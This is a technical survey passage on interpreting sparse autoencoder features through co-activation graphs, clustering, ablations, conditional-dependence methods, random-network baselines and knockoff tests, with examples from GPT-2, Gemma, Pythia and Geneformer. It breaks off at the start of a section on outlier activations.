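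Two triangles joined by one edge have seven edges in all. If each triangle is a group, it contains 3/7 of the edges, compared with the 1/4 expected by chance, so $Q = 2(3/7 - 1/4) \approx 0.36$. Putting all six nodes in one group gives $Q = 0$. The formula applies equally well to attribution graphs.

Checking every possible division would take far too long, so researchers use search procedures. The Leiden algorithm starts with every node in its own group and moves nodes between groups whenever that raises $Q$. It then splits poorly connected groups, treats each resulting group as a single node, and repeats. The older Louvain algorithm lacks the splitting step, so it can return poorly connected groups.

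Both approaches put each feature in exactly one group, although a semicolon feature might belong equally well with code and with legal prose. They will also divide a graph that has no meaningful groups, so the groups need to be checked against something other than the scores used to form them.

### Co-firing and decoder directions

One can check whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Geometry of Concepts*, using an autoencoder with about 16,000 features for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large text collection, through the model, using at most four blocks of 256 tokens per document. They counted two features as co-occurring if both exceeded an activation of 1 somewhere in the same block.

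Spectral clustering into two groups separated features for code and mathematics from features for English prose. With three groups, the prose features mostly split into one set for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. Li and colleagues call these groups "functional lobes", by analogy with the brain, though "functional" means only that the features in a lobe tend to fire in the same passages. The lobes are therefore semantic structure, not circuit structure.

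The team then clustered the same features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and measured how much one set of labels reveals about the other, using mutual information:

$$I(U;V) = \sum_{u,v} P(u,v)\,\log\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

$U$ and $V$ are a feature's labels in the two clusterings, so this is PMI averaged over pairs of labels. The team used an adjusted version that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. As a second test, they trained a classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, then evaluated it on the rest.

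The null hypothesis was that features that fire together are scattered evenly through activation space. To simulate this, the team shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters in one test and replaced the decoder directions with random ones in the other. The real values were 954 standard deviations from the null result in the first test and 74 in the second. Of the five co-occurrence scores the team tried, phi agreed best with the geometry, but all five recovered the code and mathematics lobe.

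This rules out the null hypothesis, but the number of standard deviations does not measure how strong the agreement is. With 16,000 features, chance agreement varies so little between shuffles of the labels that even a modest real overlap would be hundreds of standard deviations above chance. Features with similar decoder directions add similar vectors to the residual stream, so the result is slight evidence that features in a lobe have related effects. But the lobes are very coarse, and one with several thousand code and mathematics features is much too large to be a circuit.

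Coarse types of text are also easy to recover. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues compared their token graphs with simpler methods, and a plain histogram of each feature's top tokens gave purer clusters overall (0.854 against 0.760). The purity labels came from the same tokens, which favours the histogram, but the result still suggests that simple methods can find groups of features for code or punctuation.

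Smaller groups can show more about how features work together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found clusters whose features jointly represent a scale. In one, the matching text moves from "many of" to "almost all of" as a feature for "some of" weakens and one for "all of" strengthens. In other clusters, such as one for "how" (as in "how are you?" and "you don't realise how tough this is"), each feature corresponds to one meaning of a word, and several fire when the meaning is ambiguous. They conclude that researchers cannot always treat features as independent, especially in small autoencoders. Labelling each feature in these clusters separately would leave out the information carried by their combination.

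### Following features from layer to layer

Co-activation can also link features in different layers, which looks more like a circuit. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small over 10 million tokens. The model has 12 layers and each autoencoder has 24,576 features, which gives about 300,000 nodes and over 6 billion possible edges. They used correlation, Jaccard similarity and two one-directional scores. If $u$ is a feature in one layer and $d$ a feature in the next,

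$$\text{necessity} = P(u \text{ fires} \mid d \text{ fires}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P(d \text{ fires} \mid u \text{ fires})$$

For these scores and for Jaccard, a feature counted as firing when its activation reached 20% of its maximum, because maximums vary widely between features.

Many features pass through from one layer to the next. One chain for the word "panic" runs from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by judging when the automatic labels of paired features seemed equivalent. At this threshold, more than half of the features in each layer had no counterpart in the next, rising to about 80% in later layers.

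A feature without a counterpart in the next layer may still be present in the model if that layer's autoencoder failed to learn it. The team therefore looked for traces of the missing features in the autoencoder's reconstruction error. They found none, and suggest that the features may split or merge with others.

They also searched for features that behave like logic gates. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer 1 features also fired, one for the Baltic region and the other for place names, especially Estonian ones. Both necessity scores were at least 0.999. The paper presents this as an approximate AND gate, but a true AND gate would also require the Estonia feature to fire whenever both of the others do, which pairwise necessity does not measure.

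The team then used the Leiden and Louvain algorithms to find communities in the graphs. The simplest were chains of passed-through features, one per layer. Others ran from general to specialised features. In one, a layer 2 feature fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a layer 4 feature fires only on evidence in court. Another runs from "special" in several contexts to "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official.

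Both of these communities came from the necessity graph. Specialisation produces the pattern of 50 passages inside 1,000: the narrow feature rarely fires without the broad one, so necessity is high while Jaccard similarity stays low. (Not every community is coherent. One that Louvain found in the correlation graph covers both the name "Allen" and the name "Adams".)

Some of the links also revealed wrong labels. GPT-3.5 had described a layer 0 feature as "padding or cushioning", but the feature had a correlation of 0.99 with a layer 1 feature for flat objects used in writing and gaming. A closer look at the tokens showed that the layer 0 feature actually fires on "pad" and "pads".

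### Whether a link between layers is a causal edge

A feature that regularly fires just before another in the next layer does not necessarily cause it to fire, so Balcells and colleagues tested for causation by ablation. For each score, they sampled pairs across the range of values, set the upstream feature to zero, restored the autoencoder's reconstruction error so that it would not distort the result, and measured the change in the downstream feature. On average, the effect was larger for pairs with higher values of each score, though this relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity. They conclude that the links often correspond to causal relations but that readers should treat the graph as primarily correlational.

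A strong co-activation link between two features makes a causal edge between them more likely, but some pairs will fire together because both depend on a third feature. Ablating one feature at a time can also miss real causes when upstream features are redundant.

Even a confirmed effect may reveal little about computation, and the most reliable links in such a graph may be the least informative. The residual stream carries earlier contributions forward, so removing the layer 2 "panic" feature would probably weaken the layer 3 one even if layer 2 only passed the vector along.

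These scores barely reflect inhibition. Suppose one feature suppresses another, each fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and they never fire together. Their Jaccard similarity is 0, as it is for most unrelated pairs, and their phi is −0.01. Two features this sparse would share only one passage by chance, so sharing none barely changes either score.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, make a more general argument about scores that come from observation alone. Let $F$ be the part of the network that turns activations into an output, and suppose that all the observed activations differ from one another only along certain directions. Take any vector $\zeta$ at right angles to those directions and define

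$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

where $x_1$ is one of the observed activations. $F_\zeta$ gives exactly the same outputs as $F$ on everything observed, so every correlation, rank test or importance score comes out the same for both. But an intervention that moves the activation along $\zeta$ has a different effect in each, and by choosing $\zeta$ one can make that effect any size, positive or negative.

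How much this matters in practice depends on how much of the activation space the data cover. Guo and colleagues used groups of at most eleven prompts, so nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the observed directions. Ten million tokens would cover far more of the space.

Their measurements still show that observed activations can be a poor guide to the effects of an intervention. In four model-autoencoder pairs, they ablated single features and considered the cases where the output changed. A linear probe fitted to the observed activations predicted the direction of the change in 17–35% of these cases, compared with 91–97% for the gradient, which measures the model's local sensitivity to each activation. The probe's design may explain part of its failure, since it reads only the final token and so predicts no change when the feature fires elsewhere.

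One of their examples uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that an observational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The authors selected this example after running their main analyses, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

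### Removing indirect links

If two features fire together only because of a third, a statistical correction can remove the link between them. Suppose that feature Z fires on legal documents, X on "plaintiff" and Y on "pursuant", and that over many passages X and Y each have a correlation of 0.8 with Z. If X and Y have no other connection, their correlation with each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a co-activation graph would link them. The partial correlation measures what remains once Z is taken into account:

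$$\rho_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.64}{0.36} = 0$$

The link between X and Y disappears, and the links from each to Z remain.

The remaining links still can't be read as causal, because the same three correlations would arise if Z caused X and Y, if X caused Z and Z caused Y, or if Y caused Z and Z caused X. If the autoencoder had never learned a feature for legal documents, there would also be no Z to condition on, and the link between X and Y would remain at full strength.

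Conditioning on a third variable can even create a correlation between two variables that were uncorrelated. Suppose that X and Y are unrelated but both contribute to Z, each with a correlation of 0.6. Their partial correlation given Z is (0 − 0.36)/0.64, or about −0.56. Among passages with the same value of Z, a high X tends to go with a low Y, although neither affects the other.

With thousands of features, researchers need to condition on many others at once. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) explains that a zero in the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, means that two variables have no linear dependence given all the rest. Nodewise LASSO estimates where the non-zero entries are by predicting each feature $x_j$ from the others:

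$$\min_{\beta}\;\Big\|x_j - \sum_{k\neq j}\beta_{jk}\,x_k\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{k\neq j}|\beta_{jk}|$$

The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with non-zero coefficients become the neighbours of $j$. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* proves that, for normally distributed variables and enough data, combining these neighbourhoods recovers the true conditional independence graph. Feature activations are almost always zero, which is far from a normal distribution, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

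*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 paper, applies nodewise LASSO to sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, after a screening step and with a null from resampling. The resulting graphs were sparse, modular and stable under resampling, and many neighbourhoods linked features with related meanings. Neither decoder cosine similarity nor raw activation correlation explained the graphs well. Some of the structure appeared on both FineWeb, a collection of web text, and WMDP-bio, a biology dataset, and some on only one. The weights are the same for both datasets, so a link that appears on only one depends at least partly on the text.

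A LessWrong post, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, describes a similar procedure in more detail, with results from layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B and an autoencoder with 131,000 features. The procedure first screens for features whose activations correlate and keeps the best candidates for each feature. It then runs nodewise LASSO and keeps an edge between two features only if each is selected in the regression for the other. The author repeated this on 30 random samples, each with a matched null made by shuffling every feature's values separately, which preserves how often each feature fires but destroys all relations between features.

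The real data produced 204,609 edges that appeared in at least one sample, but the shuffled data predicted 196,273, so about 96% of them could be noise. Requiring an edge to appear in at least two samples left 57,047, compared with 1,981 predicted by the shuffled data, or about 3.5%. Only 302 edges appeared in all 30 samples. They connected 227 features, including small groups for possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", and "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb. Many of the smallest groups apparently consisted of duplicates of a single feature.

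Shuffling removes both direct and indirect relations, so beating this null shows that the features in an edge are related, but not that the relation is direct. The screening step also limits the method, because LASSO can condition only on candidates that pass it. In the example where X and Y both contribute to Z, screening would discard the pair X and Y because their raw correlation is zero. The author therefore describes the graph as a refinement of the correlation structure and warns that stability across samples of one dataset does not show that the features are faithful to the model.

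### Tidy modules without regulatory logic

Experiments have established many of the causal relations in biology, so a model of biology allows a comparison that is hard to make for language. Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million human cells. Its tokens are genes, ordered by how active they are in a cell. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and recorded which features fired at about 4 million token positions from 2,000 cells of a leukaemia cell line. A feature counted as firing if it was among the 32 strongest at that position.

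Kendiukhov linked features within each layer by PMI, kept the links that exceeded a permutation null, and ran the Leiden algorithm. This produced 141 modules, between 6 and 12 per layer, which contained 96.0–99.5% of active features. Their themes are standard textbook topics in biology. The six modules in layer 0 cover cell division, immune signalling, metabolism, protein production, protein quality control, and the cell's skeleton and adhesion. Those in layer 11 concern broader programmes such as cell differentiation and stress response. In scGPT, a model with a different design, the same procedure found 76 modules.

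Unlike Li and colleagues' lobes, these modules hardly appear in the decoder directions. Features in the same module had decoder directions only 0.075 standard deviations more similar than features in different modules. Features that fire together therefore need not have similar decoder directions, at least in this model and at this scale.

Some of the study's other co-activation results are weaker than they sound. Between 95% and 98.5% of the features without a biological label share a module with labelled ones, but Kendiukhov notes that this is almost unavoidable when so few modules contain nearly all the features. Between 97.4% and 99.8% of features have an "information highway" to a later layer, meaning a PMI above 3 with at least one feature there. A PMI of 3 means that two features fire together eight times as often as expected by chance, but each feature has over 4,000 potential partners,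 and PMI tends to be higher for rare features. By contrast, the edges in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) represent measured causal effects, each with a source, a target and a signed size, such as −3.47 from a DNA repair feature in layer 0 to a cell-division feature in layer 6.

The test of regulatory logic used data from experiments in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time in real cells. Of the 100 suppressed genes, 48 encode transcription factors, which are proteins that control the activity of other genes. A public database lists many of each factor's targets. Kendiukhov ran 20 cells per suppressed gene through Geneformer and looked for layer 11 features whose activation differed significantly from that in untreated cells. For each transcription factor, he then checked whether the top genes of the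 responding features included more of its known targets than expected by chance.

Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases, so the features do respond to changes in the cell. But the responses matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%), and Kendiukhov had set 30% as the threshold for success. To test whether the narrow training data caused this, he trained new autoencoders on a mixture that also included immune, kidney and lung cells. The best layer reached 5 of 48, and none of the five was among the original three, which looks more like random variation than improvement. He concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer itself.

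That conclusion is stronger than the test can support. The control changed the autoencoder's training data but kept its size and sparsity. Suppressing a gene affected only 2.54 features on average, so there was little to match against the database, which covers only a fraction of real regulatory relations. The test also covered only single features, and a module might respond to a suppressed gene in a pattern that none of its features shows individually.

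The knockdown test found little sign that the features encode which gene controls which. But when Kendiukhov set 50 labelled layer 11 features to zero, one at a time, many had effects in line with their semantic labels. The median feature changed Geneformer's predictions 2.36 times as much for genes that matched its label as for other genes.

The modules are also not evidence that the model represents what controls genes. Genes in the same pathway tend to be active in the same cells, so features for those genes will fire together either way. This alone can give an immune signalling module a clear theme.

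## Tests with matched texts and untrained networks

The themes of a language model's features, like those of Geneformer's modules, could come from the data rather than from anything the model has learned. Researchers can test how much of a result comes from the text and how much from the model by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Matched texts have the same meaning but different wording or notation. Untrained networks have the same architecture and receive the same texts, but their weights are random, so a result that also appears in them is not evidence of learned computation.

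### One topic in several forms

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, the LessWrong post mentioned earlier, uses 688 short texts in 241 matched sets. Most sets express the same content in three ways, such as "d/dx(x²) = 2x", "The derivative of x squared equals two x" and "The derivative with respect to x of x squared is two times x". The Python sets pair code with pseudocode only, and the non-English sets give the same phrase in Spanish, French and German, so "form" there means language. The other topics are simple arithmetic, social media posts, formal English and conversation. The author ran the texts through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B and recorded feature activations at four layers of each model, using autoencoders trained by other researchers.

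The post defines a specialist feature as one that fires on many texts of one topic in one form and on few texts from other topics. The author counted a feature as firing if its activation was at least 5.0, and admits that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary. It may also be easier to reach in later layers, where peak activations tend to be higher. The comparison texts leave out the other forms of the same topic. For example, to find specialists in symbolic calculus, the author compared the symbolic texts with texts from other topics, such as Python and German, but not with the same calculus in words. A feature that fired on calculus in every notation could therefore qualify as a specialist for all three forms, so the definition does not guarantee low overlap between the specialists for each form.

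The specialists for two forms of one topic still overlapped little, with a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma. Of the 19 pairs of forms, 6 shared no specialists in GPT-2 Small and 7 shared none in Gemma. If each form has five specialists, as in the post's worked example, one shared feature gives a similarity of 1/9, or 0.11, and two give 2/8, or 0.25, so two forms of a topic typically shared one or two specialists out of five. The post compares this with the 1.0 that perfect detectors of meaning would score. But two random lists of five from GPT-2 Small's 24,576 features would almost never share any, so the specialists are not purely detectors of form either.

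The author also compared whole activation vectors, which contain the values of all features on a text, and here the texts grouped by topic. The post's summary table and its running text give different values for the mean cosine similarity:

| Model and place in the post | Same topic, different form | Different topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, table | 0.503 | 0.137 |
| GPT-2 Small, text | 0.53 | 0.14 |
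| Gemma 2 9B, table | 0.825 | 0.695 |
| Gemma 2 9B, text | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because texts on the same topic are more similar in every row, and the margin for Gemma is 0.13 both times. A second measure, the silhouette score, compares a text's mean distance $a$ to the other texts in its group with its mean distance $b$ to those in the nearest other group:

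$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter groups. Grouping by topic scored higher than grouping by form, but only by 0.042 in GPT-2 Small and 0.080 in Gemma. In Gemma, the grouping by topic appeared only at the last layer tested.

Specialists can follow form while whole vectors follow topic because specialists are a tiny part of each vector. Suppose two texts share eight general features, each with an activation of 5, and each also has one specialist of its own with an activation of 10. The texts have no specialists in common, but the cosine similarity of their vectors is 200/300, or 0.67.

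It is less clear that the grouping by topic reflects meaning. Many matched texts share most of their words. "She thinks the meeting went pretty well today" differs from its first-person version by two words, and two versions of a social media post differ only in their emoji. Features for the shared words would make such texts similar even if the model had no representation of their meaning. Some of the topics, such as formal English, are really styles. The mathematical sets are a better test, since "8-3" and "eight minus three" have no words in common.

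### Whether the specialists affect the output

The author then set specialists to zero and checked whether the model's most likely next token changed. Each form at each layer counts as one condition. The token rarely changed in Gemma (6 of 44 conditions). GPT-2 Small was similar, with changes in 4 of 12 conditions for mathematics and 3 of 32 for the other topics tested. But a few effects were large. Removing the Spanish specialist at layer 37 of Gemma changed the next token on about 91% of prompts, and removing the German specialist at layer 10 of GPT-2 Small changed it on about 58%. Removing specialists for formal English changed almost nothing at any layer.

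In 9 of Gemma's 12 conditions for mathematics, the specialist's activation correlated with whether the model solved the problem. These correlations could reflect how hard the problems were, which ranged from "2 + 2" to logarithms and nested operations. A feature could fire more strongly on the easy ones without helping to solve them.

The post is exploratory work by one author, who claims only moderate confidence in the method and does not present the findings as new. Even a larger and more careful version would not settle the circuit structure, because a feature specialized for "8-3" and another specialized for "eight minus three" could feed the same later feature and so have the same role.

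### Why a feature may miss a rewording

A feature can also fail to fire on a reworded text because of how the autoencoder works, even if the model treats the two wordings alike. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fail to fire on texts that seemingly should activate them. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate it, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated it. They used no written labels for the features, so a bad label could not distort the result.

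Tian and colleagues applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, compared texts that had failed to activate a feature with its real examples. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for genuine examples. The top examples were therefore a fair guide to what else would activate most features, but about 6% of the features that looked interpretable failed to fire on at least half of the new texts. Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and those that stopped firing on shortened versions of their own examples, which left about a fifth of their sample.

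Some of these gaps come from feature absorption. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for autoencoders, gives the example of a feature for tokens that start with "S". It may fire on 95% of such tokens and miss the rest because narrower features represent both those remaining tokens and their first letter. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for two. Similarly, a general arithmetic feature could fail to fire on "8-3" if a narrower feature for arithmetic in symbols also represented the general concept. The matched-text study would then record a difference between notations that exists in the autoencoder but not necessarily in the model.

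The rule that selects active features can have a similar effect. In a TopK autoencoder, only the $k$ features with the highest scores can fire on a given input. A feature just above the cutoff drops out if a slight change in wording lifts a competitor past it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured this with paraphrases. They define a feature's sensitivity as

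$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; P_{x' \sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x')=1\big]$$

where $A_i(x)=1$ means that feature $i$ fires on text $x$, and $\mathrm{Para}(x)$ is a distribution over paraphrases of $x$. In other words, $S_i$ is the chance that a feature that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase.

At layer 8 of GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497. At $k = 128$, a paraphrase therefore turned off a rare feature about half the time. The number of features in the dictionary made little difference. A feature turned off in 94.1% of cases where it had been closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6% where it had been farthest away.

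Common features stayed active far more reliably, with a sensitivity of at least 0.956 in the settings Huang and colleagues compare for them. But "common" here means firing on at least half of all inputs, so such a feature would often fire on the paraphrase anyway. Huang and colleagues also note that some rare features may rightly encode wording, and these should stop firing when the wording changes.

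The low overlap in the matched-text study could come from the model's own sensitivity to notation, from absorption, or from features near a cutoff. A classifier trained directly on the residual stream would help separate these explanations. If it recognised subtraction in notations where the autoencoder's subtraction features did not activate, the failure would be in the autoencoder rather than the model. Karvonen and colleagues use the same approach to detect absorption.

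### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which they revised in January 2026, changed the model and kept the texts. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
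| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Random, from before training | Random, from before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned values | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned values |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned values |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

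In the fourth version, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores also keeps its learned values. Unlike the random networks, the noise control has layers with learned weights, but the same word enters them as a different vector every time, so a feature cannot reliably pick out any word.

The team sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model write a label for each one from its top examples. The language model then tried to predict from the label where the feature fires, using two tasks. In fuzzing, it sees texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. In detection, it only has to pick out the texts on which the feature fires. The score is the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

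In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations were also broadly closer between trained and random networks than between either and the control. Trained and random networks did differ among the smallest models, where features from random versions of Pythia-70M got relatively low label scores. This agrees with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one.

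A random network can produce features that are easy to label because it preserves much of the structure in its input. Suppose that the input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ is mostly zeros, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions change, but $z$ is as sparse as before, so an autoencoder may still recover it. Heap and colleagues found signs in experiments with small random MLPs that such networks can even make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers. In either case, a word such as "papers" enters the network as the same vector each time, and random layers add to that vector without erasing it.

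One measure did separate trained from untrained networks. For each feature, the team calculated what share $p_t$ of its activation on its top examples fell on each token $t$, and then the entropy of those shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose with depth, which suggests that later features depend less on particular tokens. In the random networks, it tended to stay low.

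High entropy alone does not show that a feature is meaningful, since the noise control had high entropy at every layer. The trained network differed in that some of its features had both high entropy and a high label score. These features fired on many different tokens, but a short description still predicted where they fired.

The examples show that labels can mislead. At layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fires on the word "trainers", whether the text is about gaming, medical simulators or running shoes. The language model's label for it begins "Nouns denoting people who train others" and also mentions units of measurement and abbreviations. Someone who read only this label might think the feature represents a concept, although the top examples show it firing on a single word.

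Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score is not sufficient evidence of learned computation, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

### How much the labelling explains

Other researchers replied that the automated labelling accounts for part of the result. A label like "fires on the word 'papers'" makes a feature's activations almost trivial to predict, so an autoencoder full of single-word features will get a high average score. The low entropy in the random networks supports this reply. It also makes the result less surprising, because few would dispute that a random network preserves word identity.

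Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B and found only slightly higher label scores for the trained network's features. They scored the labels by detection, and suggest this may partly explain why their results differ from the fuzzing results. But Heap and colleagues also report similar detection scores for trained and random networks, so the choice of task is unlikely to explain much of the similarity.

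The difference between the two networks was clearer on two other benchmarks, where features from the trained network did much better. The first, sparse probing, tests whether a simple classifier can recognise something about a text, such as its language or sentiment, from only one or a few features. The second tests whether removing features can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute, such as using a person's gender to guess their profession. The untrained network scored higher on a related test of whether removing features affects one class and leaves the others alone, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that this comparison is misleading because the untrained network's classifiers started from a lower accuracy.

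Part of the gap in sparse probing comes from the networks rather than the autoencoders. Classifiers that used the whole residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained network and 84% on the untrained one. Much of the information about a text's topic or language is therefore available without training the network, presumably because particular words indicate it. This means a feature can predict such categories well even in a network that has learned nothing about them.

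Results from random networks cannot show that the single-word features of a trained network are useless. A feature for "papers" in a trained model may feed a circuit that predicts "published". A feature for "papers" in a random network also affects later layers, but training has not shaped those effects into anything useful. The two features could have the same label, top examples and label score but completely different roles.

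### Random directions in the autoencoder

Researchers can also randomise part of the autoencoder and leave the model intact. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest of the autoencoder. In another, they fixed the encoder weights at random values. These weights largely determine which texts each feature fires on. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, they let the decoder directions move during training but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

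The soft-frozen autoencoders came close to normal ones on label scores (0.87 versus 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 versus 0.72), and did about as well on causal editing (0.73 versus 0.72). In causal editing, researchers transfer feature values from one text to another, for example from a text about Tokyo to one about Paris, and check whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

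These figures still allow a lot of learning, because a direction can turn by up to 37 degrees and keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting position. A turn of that size can give it a similarity of 0.6 to a direction that was originally orthogonal to it. With fully random directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and with a random encoder it was 0.63. The fully random versions also reconstructed activations much worse.

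Even so, random directions still score about 0.6. The editing benchmark trains a mask to choose which features to transfer, and with over 70,000 available, some combination will probably have roughly the desired effect. Successful editing with a large group of features is therefore weak evidence that the individual features are units of the model's computation.

### Knockoffs as a control for false discoveries

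Researchers often want to find the features related to a particular task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. If they test thousands of features for correlation with the label, many will pass by chance. Among 32,000 features unrelated to the label, a test with a 5% false positive rate would select about 1,600. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tries to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features, using model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that pairs each feature with an artificial copy.

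Knockoffs have to imitate the real features so well that swapping any of them with their originals would leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. They must also contain no information about the label beyond what the real features already provide. Enkhbayar builds them as if the activations followed a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\tilde{X} = X(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + U L^\top, \qquad LL^\top = 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S$$

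$X$ contains the centred activations, with one row per text and one column per feature. $U$ is fresh random noise, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix with every diagonal entry equal to $s$. Each knockoff has the same variance as its original and the same covariance with every other feature. Its covariance with its original is that variance minus $s$. For instance, the knockoff of a feature for "terrible" is still correlated with features for "awful" and "boring", but any relation it has to negative reviews comes only through the real features.

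A penalised regression then predicts the label from the features and their knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight on feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight on its knockoff, the test statistic is $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$. A feature that adds nothing should lose to its knockoff as often as it wins. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects every feature with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ for which

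$$1 + N_-(t) \;\le\; q\,N_+(t)$$

$N_+(t)$ is the number of features with a statistic of $t$ or more, $N_-(t)$ is the number with a statistic of $-t$ or less, and $q$ is the target false discovery rate, here 0.1.

Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews labeled for sentiment, and an autoencoder for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. He tested only the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768, and 129 of them (25.2%) passed. The threshold allows 129 selections only if at most 11 features had equally large negative values, since (1 + 11)/129 is about 0.093 and a twelfth would push the ratio above 0.1.

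He concludes that about a quarter of the features tested carry genuine information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion is too strong, because a feature for dates or commas can be real without predicting sentiment. Features that do relate to sentiment can also fail the test, because it measures what each one adds to all the others. If two features nearly always fire together, neither adds much to the other, and the test may reject both.

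The guarantee for the 129 features that passed depends on the normal approximation, which fits sparse activations badly, as with the LASSO graphs. Enkhbayar also reports, as a sign of genuine separation, that the selected features' average statistic was 5.4 times the average magnitude among the rejected ones. But the method selects features for having large statistics, so a considerable gap would appear in any case.

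Even if all 129 associations are real, they are associations with labels that people gave to the reviews. The calculation uses only these labels and the activations at layer 3, so it would give the same result if the selected features had no effect on the later layers or the model's output. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association with a task does not imply causal importance and proposes combining knockoffs with interventions.

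The results of Heap and colleagues suggest that an untrained transformer would also have features for single words such as "terrible". These features would be associated with negative reviews, and some would probably pass the knockoff test even though the network had never learned to use them. Replacing the human label with the model's own prediction would bring the test closer to the model's behaviour. But a feature could still be associated with that prediction without contributing to it, for example if both depended on the same word in the review.

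## Features that fire only at extreme values, layer by layer

Enkhbayar chose the features he tested by their average activation, but a high average can come from rare, extreme activations or from frequent, small ones. A feature that reaches 156 on one token in 1,024 and is zero on the rest has about the same average as a feature that fires at 1.5 on every tenth token. To find out what the rarely firing feature does, a researcher has to know which tokens produce the extreme value, and whether that value depends on the text or only on how the network processes certain positions.

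### Three things called outliers

Researchers use the word "outlier" for properties of three different objects:

| | What is extreme | On which tokens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme feature value | One autoencoder feature's activation | A few | A feature that usually stays below 1 reaches 156 |
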